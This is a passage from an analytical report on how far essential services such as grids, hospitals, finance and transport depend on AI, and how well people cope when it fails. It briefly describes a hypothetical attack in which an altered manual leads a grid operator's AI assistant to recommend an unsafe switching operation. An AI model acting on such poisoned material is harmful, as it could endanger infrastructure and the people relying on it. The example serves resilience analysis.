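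A city might use an AI system to run its water network, and its engineers might use the same system to find faults, look up manuals and write commands for the pumps. In an outage, the engineers would lose both the system running the network and the tools they use to repair it. The Rogers engineers knew how to fix a router once they could reach one, but engineers who relied on AI for this work might not know how to do it themselves.

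### Why control returned, and what inquiries miss

People regained control after each of these failures, usually within a day and almost always within two weeks. In many cases protective equipment had shut machines down before they were damaged, so operators mostly had to restart them rather than rebuild them. The organisations still employed people who understood the systems, and they could get help from places that had not failed. Everyone involved also agreed that service should be restored.

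An outage can kill people before a society regains full control of the service. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that the North American blackout led to about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone.

A list of famous outages also gives a distorted picture of how often failures spread. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, but a fault that an operator contains in ten minutes may be recorded only in a logbook. The two Swiss lines that failed before Italy's blackout had also failed in September 2000 without causing a national blackout, and few people outside the industry have heard of that incident. Public attention has a similar bias. Downdetector received nearly six million reports of problems in the United States in the week to 16 November 2026, the most in a year. Yet Walker reports that it counted only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with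 a typical five. Those outages drew attention because they affected unusually prominent services within a few days of each other.

Official reports are written only when officials still have the means to investigate, so the failures they describe nearly always end in recovery. These cases therefore cannot show that every future failure would end the same way. They are better evidence about the conditions that made recovery possible, above all skilled staff and working systems elsewhere. A long period of reliance on AI could erode staff skills, and a worldwide failure of one widely used model could leave fewer working systems elsewhere.

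Inquiries also begin because something has stopped working. The blackout in Ohio led investigators to the alarm that had gone silent two hours earlier. If a service kept running but was no longer accountable to the people who need it, investigators would have no moment of failure to examine and no restoration time to record.

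## Field data: how far AI and a few suppliers stand between people and essential services

Inquiries describe services that have stopped. Researchers mostly find out how much running services use AI by surveying the organisations that provide them. These surveys give evidence about the first step of the chain, in which AI comes to stand between people and what they need. But counting the users of AI doesn't show how well any of them would manage without it.

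The figures also mean little unless we know what the AI does. It may give advice, such as a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand that an engineer uses to decide which power stations to run. It may act under supervision, taking steps that a person has approved or can stop in time, or it may act alone.

### Electricity

Three surveys give a rough picture of how electricity companies use AI. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* covers what utilities use AI for. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports on the consulting firm Deloitte's April 2026 survey of executives at 60 US utilities. S&P Global asked energy and utility companies how thoroughly they had adopted different kinds of AI, including generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

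| Survey | Finding | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| L.E.K. Consulting | 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand | Normally advises |
| L.E.K. Consulting | 53% use it to monitor equipment and predict faults | Normally advises |
| Deloitte | All are testing or using traditional AI, and 68% generative AI | Not stated |
| Deloitte | 38% are testing or using agentic AI | Not stated, but it could act alone |
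| S&P Global | 35% call generative AI "fully integrated", and 27% agentic AI | Not stated |

Deloitte's figures count small trials the same as systems that whole companies rely on. S&P Global's figures sound stronger, but only 23% of companies said they had fully integrated pattern recognition, the kind of AI that spots a failing transformer. Some managers may also count a writing assistant on every desk as full integration. For agentic AI, 27% of companies reported full integration, and 38% expected to have it within a year.

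Sources closer to utility operations describe AI that mostly advises. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that managers from three large US utilities described a similarly cautious approach at a 2026 industry conference. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, gives examples. California's grid operator is testing an assistant that reads outage reports and picks out what matters, leaving the decisions to staff. Engineers at Southern California Edison ask a chatbot for help with faults in the company's communications network. A chatbot at the British supplier Octopus Energy handles 44% of customer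 inquiries, the work of about 250 people.

In a few cases AI already acts on the grid. Stewart and colleagues describe a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart meter data to predict which transformers will fail, and can reroute power automatically. Some utilities in fire-prone areas use AI to watch for dangerous conditions near power lines, and a warning can trigger a shutdown of the line. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into direct control of physical equipment, and that some are exploring agentic AI for battery, solar and wind farms. He gives no figures for how common this is, and he has a commercial interest in warning about it because he runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such equipment.

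An AI system that a survey correctly records as advisory can still cause an accident. *SoK* describes a hypothetical case in which a grid company uses an AI assistant that consults manuals, maintenance records and notes from suppliers. An attacker alters one of these documents, and the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks reasonable but is unsafe. The operator, short of time and faced with too many alarms, follows the recommendation. Other software then reuses the false information, which delays the repair.

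Surveys of executives may also miss uses of AI, and dependencies on it, that the executives don't know about. *SoK* uses the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that staff use without approval or any record, for example to write code or diagnose a fault.

On 17 September 2026, New York State's regulators opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electricity utilities, citing a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists equipment inspection, outage modelling and customer service, which are mostly advisory or clerical uses. But the utilities may find the reports hard to write. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to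 manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

### Finance, health care, transport and logistics

Finance has unusually clear figures on autonomy. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed 118 firms and found that 75% used AI. Some automated decision-making took place in 55% of the uses that firms reported. In 24% the AI made decisions but people handled critical or ambiguous cases, and it decided alone in only 2%. These figures are now two years old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood their AI, while 46% said they partially understood it, so many of the people supervising these systems may not have been able to judge them.

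In American hospitals, AI mainly advises staff. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023, for instance to flag patients whose condition might worsen. A nurse or doctor then decides what to do. Of the hospitals with such models, 79% used ones from the company that supplied their electronic patient records. These hospitals could lose access to both their records and the models' warnings in the same outage.

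Driverless taxis are the most visible example of AI acting alone. Waymo carries paying passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel, although remote staff can give a car guidance when its software requests it. Few cities depend on these taxis yet, because stranded passengers can still take a bus or an ordinary taxi. That would change if driverless cars put the other services out of business.

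Amazon announced in 2025 that it had installed its millionth warehouse robot and was introducing an AI model to coordinate the robots' movements. It expected the model to cut their travel time by 10%. The model directs the robots itself because people could not approve every turn. People still work in these warehouses, but they would probably struggle to take over the robots' work at short notice, because many of the buildings have shelves and aisles laid out for machines.

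### AI and infrastructure that need each other

AI also depends on the services it helps to run. This two-way dependence is central to a December 2026 study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The study follows a year of research and an earlier paper on the concentration of cloud computing.

AI's demand for electricity can create problems that people then need AI to solve. Data centres are adding demand faster than companies can build power lines and power stations, according to Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative. Their demand is also harder to predict because it follows the computers' workload, while household demand largely follows the weather and the time of day. Stewart and colleagues argue that planners now face more combinations of choices than people can work through, and so turn to AI. They warn that engineers may become used to not understanding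 the grid on which the AI depends.

Water could form a similar loop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that controls the water supply used to cool data centres. If the system failed, the data centres might overheat, stopping the other AI services that run in them. The cascade would run both ways only if the water controller itself relied on one of those data centres.

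A milder version happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city and many Waymo taxis stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had enough staff to handle scattered problems, but they could not keep up when requests came from across the fleet at once.

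Pendleton and colleagues think the time to prevent such weaknesses is short, and that changes will later become difficult and prohibitively expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. Requiring a manual control while a company is installing a system is much cheaper than adding one after the company has rebuilt its operations around the software. The current boom in AI investment could also pay for such measures.

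The comparison with the internet is good evidence that late repairs are costly, but weaker evidence that they become impossible, since utilities have kept their networks running and gradually improved their security. AI might be different if it also replaced the staff who would make the repairs.

They base their remedies on established methods of introducing new technology into critical systems, and address them to state and federal governments as well as companies. In a separate piece, *From Code to Concrete*, one of the three, Bob Kolasky, calls for mapping the systems that make AI possible, strengthening them, and testing whether the failure of one component would bring down the rest. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, which would make federal help with security available (SC Media, *Report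 calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026).

These measures would make AI less likely to stop working, but they would not help a water company that had no other way to run its pumps if the AI did stop. If AI became more reliable, the company might even decide that it no longer needed a manual crew.

### A small number of suppliers

Thousands of organisations can each choose their own AI product and still rely on the same few companies. *SoK* describes the layers beneath a finished product, which include training data, the model, specialised chips, cloud computing and the channels that deliver updates. Two hospitals might buy software from competing firms without knowing that both products use the same model.

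In the British survey of financial firms, about a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The top three cloud providers received 73% of firms' mentions of cloud providers, and the top three model providers received 44% of mentions of model providers. A bank that used a model to summarise meetings counted as much as one that used it to detect fraud, so the survey shows which suppliers firms use, but not how much would stop if one failed.

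When Britain's competition regulator finished investigating cloud computing in 2025, it found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Some of those who stayed were presumably satisfied, but the regulator also found technical and commercial barriers to switching, including fees for moving data out. In Emerson's terms, these barriers add to customers' dependence.

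Small organisations have the least choice. Stewart and colleagues found that large utilities can test several AI tools and build some of their own, while small ones usually buy a finished product and lack the bargaining power to get it changed. Many adopt AI despite their doubts, because they fear missing out on savings.

Financial regulators are worried about this concentration but can't yet measure it well. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data and agreed definitions. It singled out reliance on a few suppliers of generative AI as something to watch. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned that if many banks used the same model, a weakness in it could lead all of them to misjudge the same risk.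 This could do damage even while each bank saw its own software working normally.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A utility might protect itself by buying two AI systems from different companies and having each check the other. The value of the second system depends almost entirely on how often both are wrong at once. Suppose each gives a wrong instruction 2% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong 0.04% of the time. But if the second system is wrong in half of the cases where the first is, both will be wrong 1% of the time, which is 25 times as often.

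*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make more similar mistakes. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Another 2025 study, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved.

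Two better models may still be wrong together less often than two poor ones, because each makes fewer mistakes. The finding mainly means that a second model adds less protection than its accuracy alone suggests. Researchers measured this on test questions, using models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the percentages may differ for pump controllers.

Buying from a second supplier also helps little if both products use the same model. Even separately built models may share a weakness. Kolt and colleagues point out that an attack that works against one model can also work against others with a similar design.

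### Firms that many others need

Tax records have also made ordinary supply chains easier to measure. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem et al., 2022) used value-added tax records to reconstruct who sold to whom among about 92,000 Hungarian firms in 2017. It then calculated how much of the country's output would disappear if any one of them failed.

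The calculation removes a firm, so its customers lose a supply and its suppliers lose a customer. Those firms cut their own production, which affects the firms they deal with, and the calculation repeats until nothing changes. A factory that runs out of an essential part stops, whatever else it has in stock, while losing a less important input only reduces its output. The model also assumes that customers can replace a small supplier more easily than one that dominates its market.

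Suppose an economy has three firms. A bolt maker produces 10% of output, a pump maker produces 60%, and an installer produces 30%. The pump maker can't work without the bolts, and half of the installer's business depends on the pumps. If the bolt maker fails, the economy loses that firm's 10%, the pump maker's 60% and half of the installer's 30%. This total loss of 85% can't be predicted from the bolt maker's sales alone.

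Diem and colleagues found that 0.035% of the Hungarian firms, or about 32 companies, were so important that the failure of any one would affect about 23% of national production. The effects were similar because these firms relied on each other for essential supplies, so the loss of one brought down much the same group. A firm's size did not explain its importance. Diem and colleagues concluded that adding suppliers at a few critical points could reduce the risk considerably.

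Like the cascades in the network models, these losses depend on assumptions about how firms can respond. Real managers would use up stocks, import parts or redesign a product, and a government would probably rescue a company that a quarter of the economy relied on. The 23% is best understood as the loss before people adapt.

Diem and colleagues (2024) later compared a fuller network of 243,399 Hungarian firms with the usual method, which groups firms by industry. They found that the usual method underestimated losses by up to 37%. Two firms in the same industry may have quite different customers and suppliers, and an industry average hides a firm that others can't replace.

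Neither study was about AI, and their method would need changes to cover AI suppliers properly. The data record sales within Hungary, so a foreign cloud company might hardly appear. The 2022 model also treated physical goods as the essential inputs to manufacturing and services as less important. That is reasonable for an advertising agency but would be a serious mistake for software a factory can't start without. An invoice doesn't show which kind of service the factory has bought.

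### Failures that AI prevents

AI can also keep services running. Entergy Louisiana's system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and saved more than 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about an hour and a half per outage. These figures, which Stewart and colleagues took from the trade press, involve some guesswork because nobody can be certain which transformers would have failed. Still, it is far better to replace a worn transformer at a quiet time than to lose it in a heatwave. Stewart and colleagues also cite research in which AI forecasts combined with live sensor data reduced imbalances between supply and demand by up to 30%.

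Stronger evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can run controlled trials. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI marked suspicious areas on breast scans and sorted the scans by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist instead of the usual two. Radiologists still made the diagnosis. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

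Refusing AI therefore also carries risks. Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of doing without it as high for fault detection, because slower detection can mean longer outages and more danger from fallen lines. They rated them as moderate for autonomous grid control and low for predicting maintenance needs. These ratings are expert judgements that partly reflect an expectation that grids will become too complicated for people to manage unaided. If that expectation is correct, keeping a manual fallback will become harder as AI becomes more useful.

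### Whether a fallback exists

Hardly any of these figures indicate what would happen if the AI stopped. Two of the best-documented successes show that the AI's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to this. In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in some of its data centres, after two years of using it only for recommendations, and reported energy savings of about 30%. Operators could still turn it off at any time, and the cooling would go back to its ordinary automatic rules. In the Swedish trial the AI only advised, but if hospitals used the time it saved to employ far fewer radiologists, they could not return to the old method without long delays.

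Stewart and colleagues similarly distinguish between two tools that a survey might put in the same category. If a utility lost the software that locates faults, its engineers could probably find them by hand, but if it lost the system that manages outages as a whole, customers could wait much longer for their power to return. They recommend that every AI system have a manual override and switch to a safe mode when its results look wrong. They also note that the override may not be robust, and that staff who have stopped checking the equipment may have lost the skill to take over.

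AI is also most likely to need replacing during a crisis. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI performs well under the kinds of uncertainty that appear in its training data but performs poorly in cascading failures that go beyond them. They propose four levels of human oversight, chosen based on the task's complexity and risk and how bad a mistake would be. This approach works only if the overseers can still run the service.

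The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, is developing AI to speed up studies of how new power stations would affect its network. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the AI might shorten them by up to 80%. The operator is deliberately keeping conventional studies as an option for applicants, so engineers will continue to do them, at least while enough applicants request them.

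Lee suggests that organisations ask whether they could operate by hand, or with older systems, if an AI supplier went out of business overnight. This is a better question than whether they use AI, but a manager who has never tried operating that way can only guess at the answer. New York's regulators could learn more by asking each utility when it last ran without its AI, for how long, and how many of the people who did the work then are still employed there.

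## Cut-offs: what happened when a service was banned, withdrawn or interrupted

Some people have lost access to AI because of a government ban, a supplier's withdrawal or a fault, and so found out how well they manage without it. When such an event affects some users and not others, researchers can compare the two groups much as they would in a trial, and they call it a natural experiment. These cases provide evidence about the second and third steps of the chain, in which a link breaks and people try to replace it. Most were brief, and few involved anything people need to stay alive, so they can't show how a city would cope with losing its water software for a long time.

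### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ruled that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data used to train ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for four weeks. Economists could measure the effect on programmers because many programmers work on GitHub, a website that records who made each change to a public project and when.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all. To estimate the ban's effect, they measured how activity changed between the four working days before the ban and the four after it, and subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. This removes the influence of anything that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

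Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban had no significant overall effect on how much the Italian programmers produced or how good it was. The one exception was that the Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. On an average day about 1.4% of the programmers closed at least one, and the ban lowered this by nearly half a percentage point. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they struggled to correct, or had been distracting them. Today's models write far better code, so a ban is unlikely to help novices now.

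The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a more dramatic result, with output falling by about 50% for two working days and then recovering. That figure referred to software releases, which are rare. The chance that a programmer with a listed employer would release something on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%, while broader measures of activity showed no clear change. The 2024 paper replaced this version, using a much larger sample and different measures.

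Four days may be too short to see the full effect, because programmers can finish work they have already planned. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. The average Italian in their data made about six contributions a week, so this is roughly two fewer contributions every five weeks. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages. Unlike Kreitmeir and Raschky, Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' productivity benefited most from ChatGPT.

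The two studies covered different periods, but they also used different measures and comparison countries, so timing alone may not explain why their results disagree. Both estimates also average over everyone on GitHub, including people who had never used ChatGPT, so the effect on heavy users could have been larger.

Italians could still use other AI tools during the ban, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Many people also got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a computer appear to be in another country, and in use of Tor, which hides a user's location. The experiment therefore measured the effect of losing one convenient tool when others were available.

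The ban seems to have affected financial analysts too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), they reported that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology fell by about 9% relative to the least exposed. That fall reflects what investors feared, and some of them may have expected a longer ban or stricter rules.

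### Investors during ChatGPT outages

An outage is a cleaner test than a ban in one respect, because users get no warning and have little time to find a workaround. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied US share trading during eight large ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours and happened at different times of day, so ordinary trading patterns are unlikely to explain the results.

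Trading volume fell during the ChatGPT outages. Two articles from the researchers' university report different drops. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) gives roughly 10% of average volume, and *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) gives roughly 6%. Trading slowed only about half an hour into an outage. If ChatGPT had been placing the trades, the drop should have been immediate, so investors were probably using it to read and interpret news before deciding. The drop was also larger for companies that had just published news and for companies owned mostly by institutions that trade often.

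WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which small investors' trades had begun to match the sentiment that AI identified in company news, but stopped matching it whenever ChatGPT went down.

These effects are large for a product less than a year old, but the harm was slight. An investor who postpones a trade for two hours may lose or save some money. Cheng told Lee that it was unwarranted to fear that an outage of one AI tool would shut down the market, because large institutions use several competing tools.

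### Outages in 2025 and 2026

People now use AI for much more of their work, and outages are common. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 companies since January 2025. Up to mid-October 2026, at least one of 17 AI developers had a disruption affecting programmers' tools in about one hour in seven. Most of these disruptions affected a single company, so programmers usually had an alternative.

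Wu used the register to study people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public ledger on which people trade digital currencies. Ethereum records both the publication of a new program and the trades it later makes, so researchers can see whether an AI outage stops people from building software, stops the software from running, or both.

On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders publishing new programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day and 66% the day after, then rose to 123%, although the rise could be chance. Over the four days, traders published about 15% fewer programs than usual. Wu attributes this pattern to the outage delaying software at several stages of preparation, after which people catch up. The same traders published unrelated programs at the normal rate, which makes a general slowdown unlikely.

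The outages barely affected the trading programs already in use. One common type of trade, which profits from price differences between exchanges, ran at 99% of its usual rate during outages. A program competing for these trades has to act within milliseconds, and a request to a large AI model takes seconds, so programmers use AI to write the software but not to run it. Programs that sell off the collateral of borrowers in trouble, however, made far fewer trades during outages, and Wu could not establish whether the outages were responsible.

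The same distinction would matter for a city's water supply. If engineers used AI only to write the software that controls the pumps, an AI outage would delay the next update but leave the water running. If the software had to query an AI model before opening a valve, the same outage could stop the pumps.

Wu's result is good evidence that some professional work now slows sharply without AI. It is weaker evidence about how quickly reliance has grown, because Wu studied a small group of specialists and measured only the publication of new trading programs. The gap between Wu's fall of a third and the 6.4% in Italy therefore doesn't show that reliance has grown fivefold.

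In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Most were students, and the others included a software developer, an English teacher and a DJ. They worked more slowly, accepted lower standards and put off or abandoned some tasks. The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". Several participants disliked asking colleagues for help because they felt it was a burden, though some found the help better than a chatbot's.

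Ten volunteers cannot represent a workforce, and the study may have missed the people with the most to lose. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Another participant had been putting work off and planned to start once the study was over. Postponing work is a sensible response to a short interruption, and it fits the pattern among Wu's traders. But it also means that a long outage would do more harm than short ones suggest, and some needs, such as an ambulance, cannot be postponed at all.

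Some workers manage better. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it went down, they kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it. Whether people gain or lose skill from using AI probably depends on the job and how they use the tool.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Unlike an outage, which ends when engineers fix the fault, a deliberate cut-off lasts until someone decides to reverse it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. These were ordinary office services, not AI, but many organisations now get AI from Microsoft under similar contracts.

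Nayara's staff lost Outlook email and Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meetings service. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that Microsoft was restricting access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products", although it had paid for its licences in full. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, the refiner argued that neither Indian nor US law required the suspension, and turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary email.

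Nayara also went to the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored full service on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing (Rediff, 2025). The court recorded that the immediate problem was over and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. It did not have to decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the European Union (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025). The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, but Microsoft may have had other reasons.

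It is hard to tell how much damage the suspension did. Nayara's lawyers had told the court that staff could not access the emails and data they needed for daily operations. After service returned, the company announced that there had been "no disruption to business continuity", ThePrint reported. Nayara had good reason to stress the harm while asking for a court order, and to reassure customers afterwards. Both statements could also be true if the refinery's machinery kept working while office staff struggled.

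### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called a government's use of an international network to pressure others "weaponized interdependence". Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect.

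Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian organisation whose messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. The banks had joined because the network was useful, so being cut off hurt them.

Nayara's case fits this pattern, with Microsoft as the hub. The European Union had no authority over an Indian refinery, but it could influence a company that does a lot of business in Europe. Emerson's theory of dependence also fits the case, except that the pressure did not come from the supplier. A city that checks only whether its supplier is trustworthy would overlook the governments that can give the supplier orders.

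Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint for AI, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The United States has restricted their sale to China for several years, but the rules keep changing. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China some chips, including Nvidia's H200, by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. In May, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the bureau clarified that companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there needed a licence even for chips delivered elsewhere.

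A developer that cannot get new chips can keep running a finished model on the computers it still has. As with Wu's traders, the cut-off would more likely delay the next product than stop the current one.

In each of these cases, people controlled whether the service stayed available, so the users who were cut off lost control to other people and not to AI. Those users know who made the decision and can try to change that person's mind, and a later government may reverse it. A society could also lose control this way without any machine malfunctioning, if a few people controlled all the services it depended on and nobody could make them give up that control.

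### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders decided to stop using Anthropic's AI, so the department had to replace it. Anthropic's contracts with the US military prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

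In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The 180-day period ended on 2 September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified work by October. On that schedule the change would take almost seven months.

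Few customers are better placed than the Pentagon to replace an AI supplier. It has an enormous budget, at least three capable companies could supply a substitute, and it chose the cut-off date itself and kept Claude running while it prepared the replacements. A water company whose supplier went bankrupt overnight would have none of these advantages. But a military with thousands of classified systems also has more to move, so seven months is a poor estimate of how long others would need.

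Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down a wider campaign in which other agencies and military contractors were told to cut ties with the company, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems by two votes to one. The lawsuits limited the damage to Anthropic's other business but did not keep Claude in the Pentagon.

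The dispute also shows that a supplier can have power over a customer without cutting off service. Anthropic's terms limited what the military could do with software it had already adopted, and the Pentagon could escape those limits only by finding another supplier. People will disagree about whether the limits were a useful safeguard or a private company's interference in public decisions.

### What made a cut-off easier to survive

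| Case | Who cut the service | What users could turn to | Time until the service returned or a replacement was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI, after a regulator's ruling | Other AI tools, and ways round the block | 4 weeks |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after European sanctions | Email from an Indian company | Service back 12 days after the sanctions |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The Pentagon | Models from three rivals | Almost 7 months |

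The effect of a cut-off depended most on whether people had a substitute. Italian programmers could open another chatbot within minutes, which probably explains much of the weak effect in the first week. But ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time on 3 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). An investor who kept several chatbots in case one failed, as Cheng described, could have lost access to all of them that day.

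Rival AI companies can fail together because they rent computers or network services from the same firms. Oh and colleagues cite November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also disrupted ChatGPT. In Wu's register, trouble at a cloud provider accounted for 27% of the disruptions to programmers' AI tools that had a stated cause. But most reports gave no cause, so the true share could be quite different.

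Advance notice gives people time to test a substitute before they need it. The Pentagon had months of notice, while Nayara described the suspension of its service as abrupt. Investors had no notice of an outage, but they could wait for it to end.

A substitute service may be of little use if the customer can't retrieve its data from the old one. A new email account lets staff write to each other again, but it doesn't contain last month's contracts. If a water company's maintenance records and pipe maps exist only in its supplier's system, a rival supplier wouldn't know where the valves are, even if it could deliver a working controller the next day.

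Legal recourse worked best where the supplier was bound by a contract and subject to a local court. Nayara had bought its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary and got them back within two days of the court's notice. A Chinese developer that was refused chips would be in a much weaker position, because the seller would be obeying US law. Italy's users did not need to sue, because OpenAI could satisfy the regulator by addressing its privacy concerns.

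A city could write several of these protections into its contract, including six months' notice, a regular copy of its data in a form that another supplier can read, and the right to sue in its local courts. It would have to pay separately for a second system that does not share the first one's weaknesses, and for a crew that can work the valves if both systems fail.

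## Experiments on skill: whether people can take over when the AI stops

A city that loses its pump software needs people who can work the valves, but the people it employs to do this may have lost the skill. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators to handle abnormal conditions, which is the hardest part of the job. But operators learn to handle abnormal conditions by doing the routine work that the machine now does. A more reliable machine leaves them with less practice before an emergency.

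People can become unable to take over in three ways. An engineer who once worked the valves by hand may forget how. A new engineer who has only watched the software may never learn. The city may lay both of them off. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by a European medical society, calls forgetting "deskilling" and never learning "never-skilling". Refresher practice might be enough for the experienced engineer, but the new one needs full training, and a city without engineers must first find new ones.

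Experiments on skill are relevant to the third step of the chain, in which people try to replace a severed link in time. Most have tested whether individuals forget skills or fail to learn them over minutes or months. They can't show whether a whole organisation could keep a service running.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have faced Bainbridge's problem for decades, because autopilots and navigation computers do much of their work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. A copilot working with the researchers carried out each pilot's orders but gave no advice.

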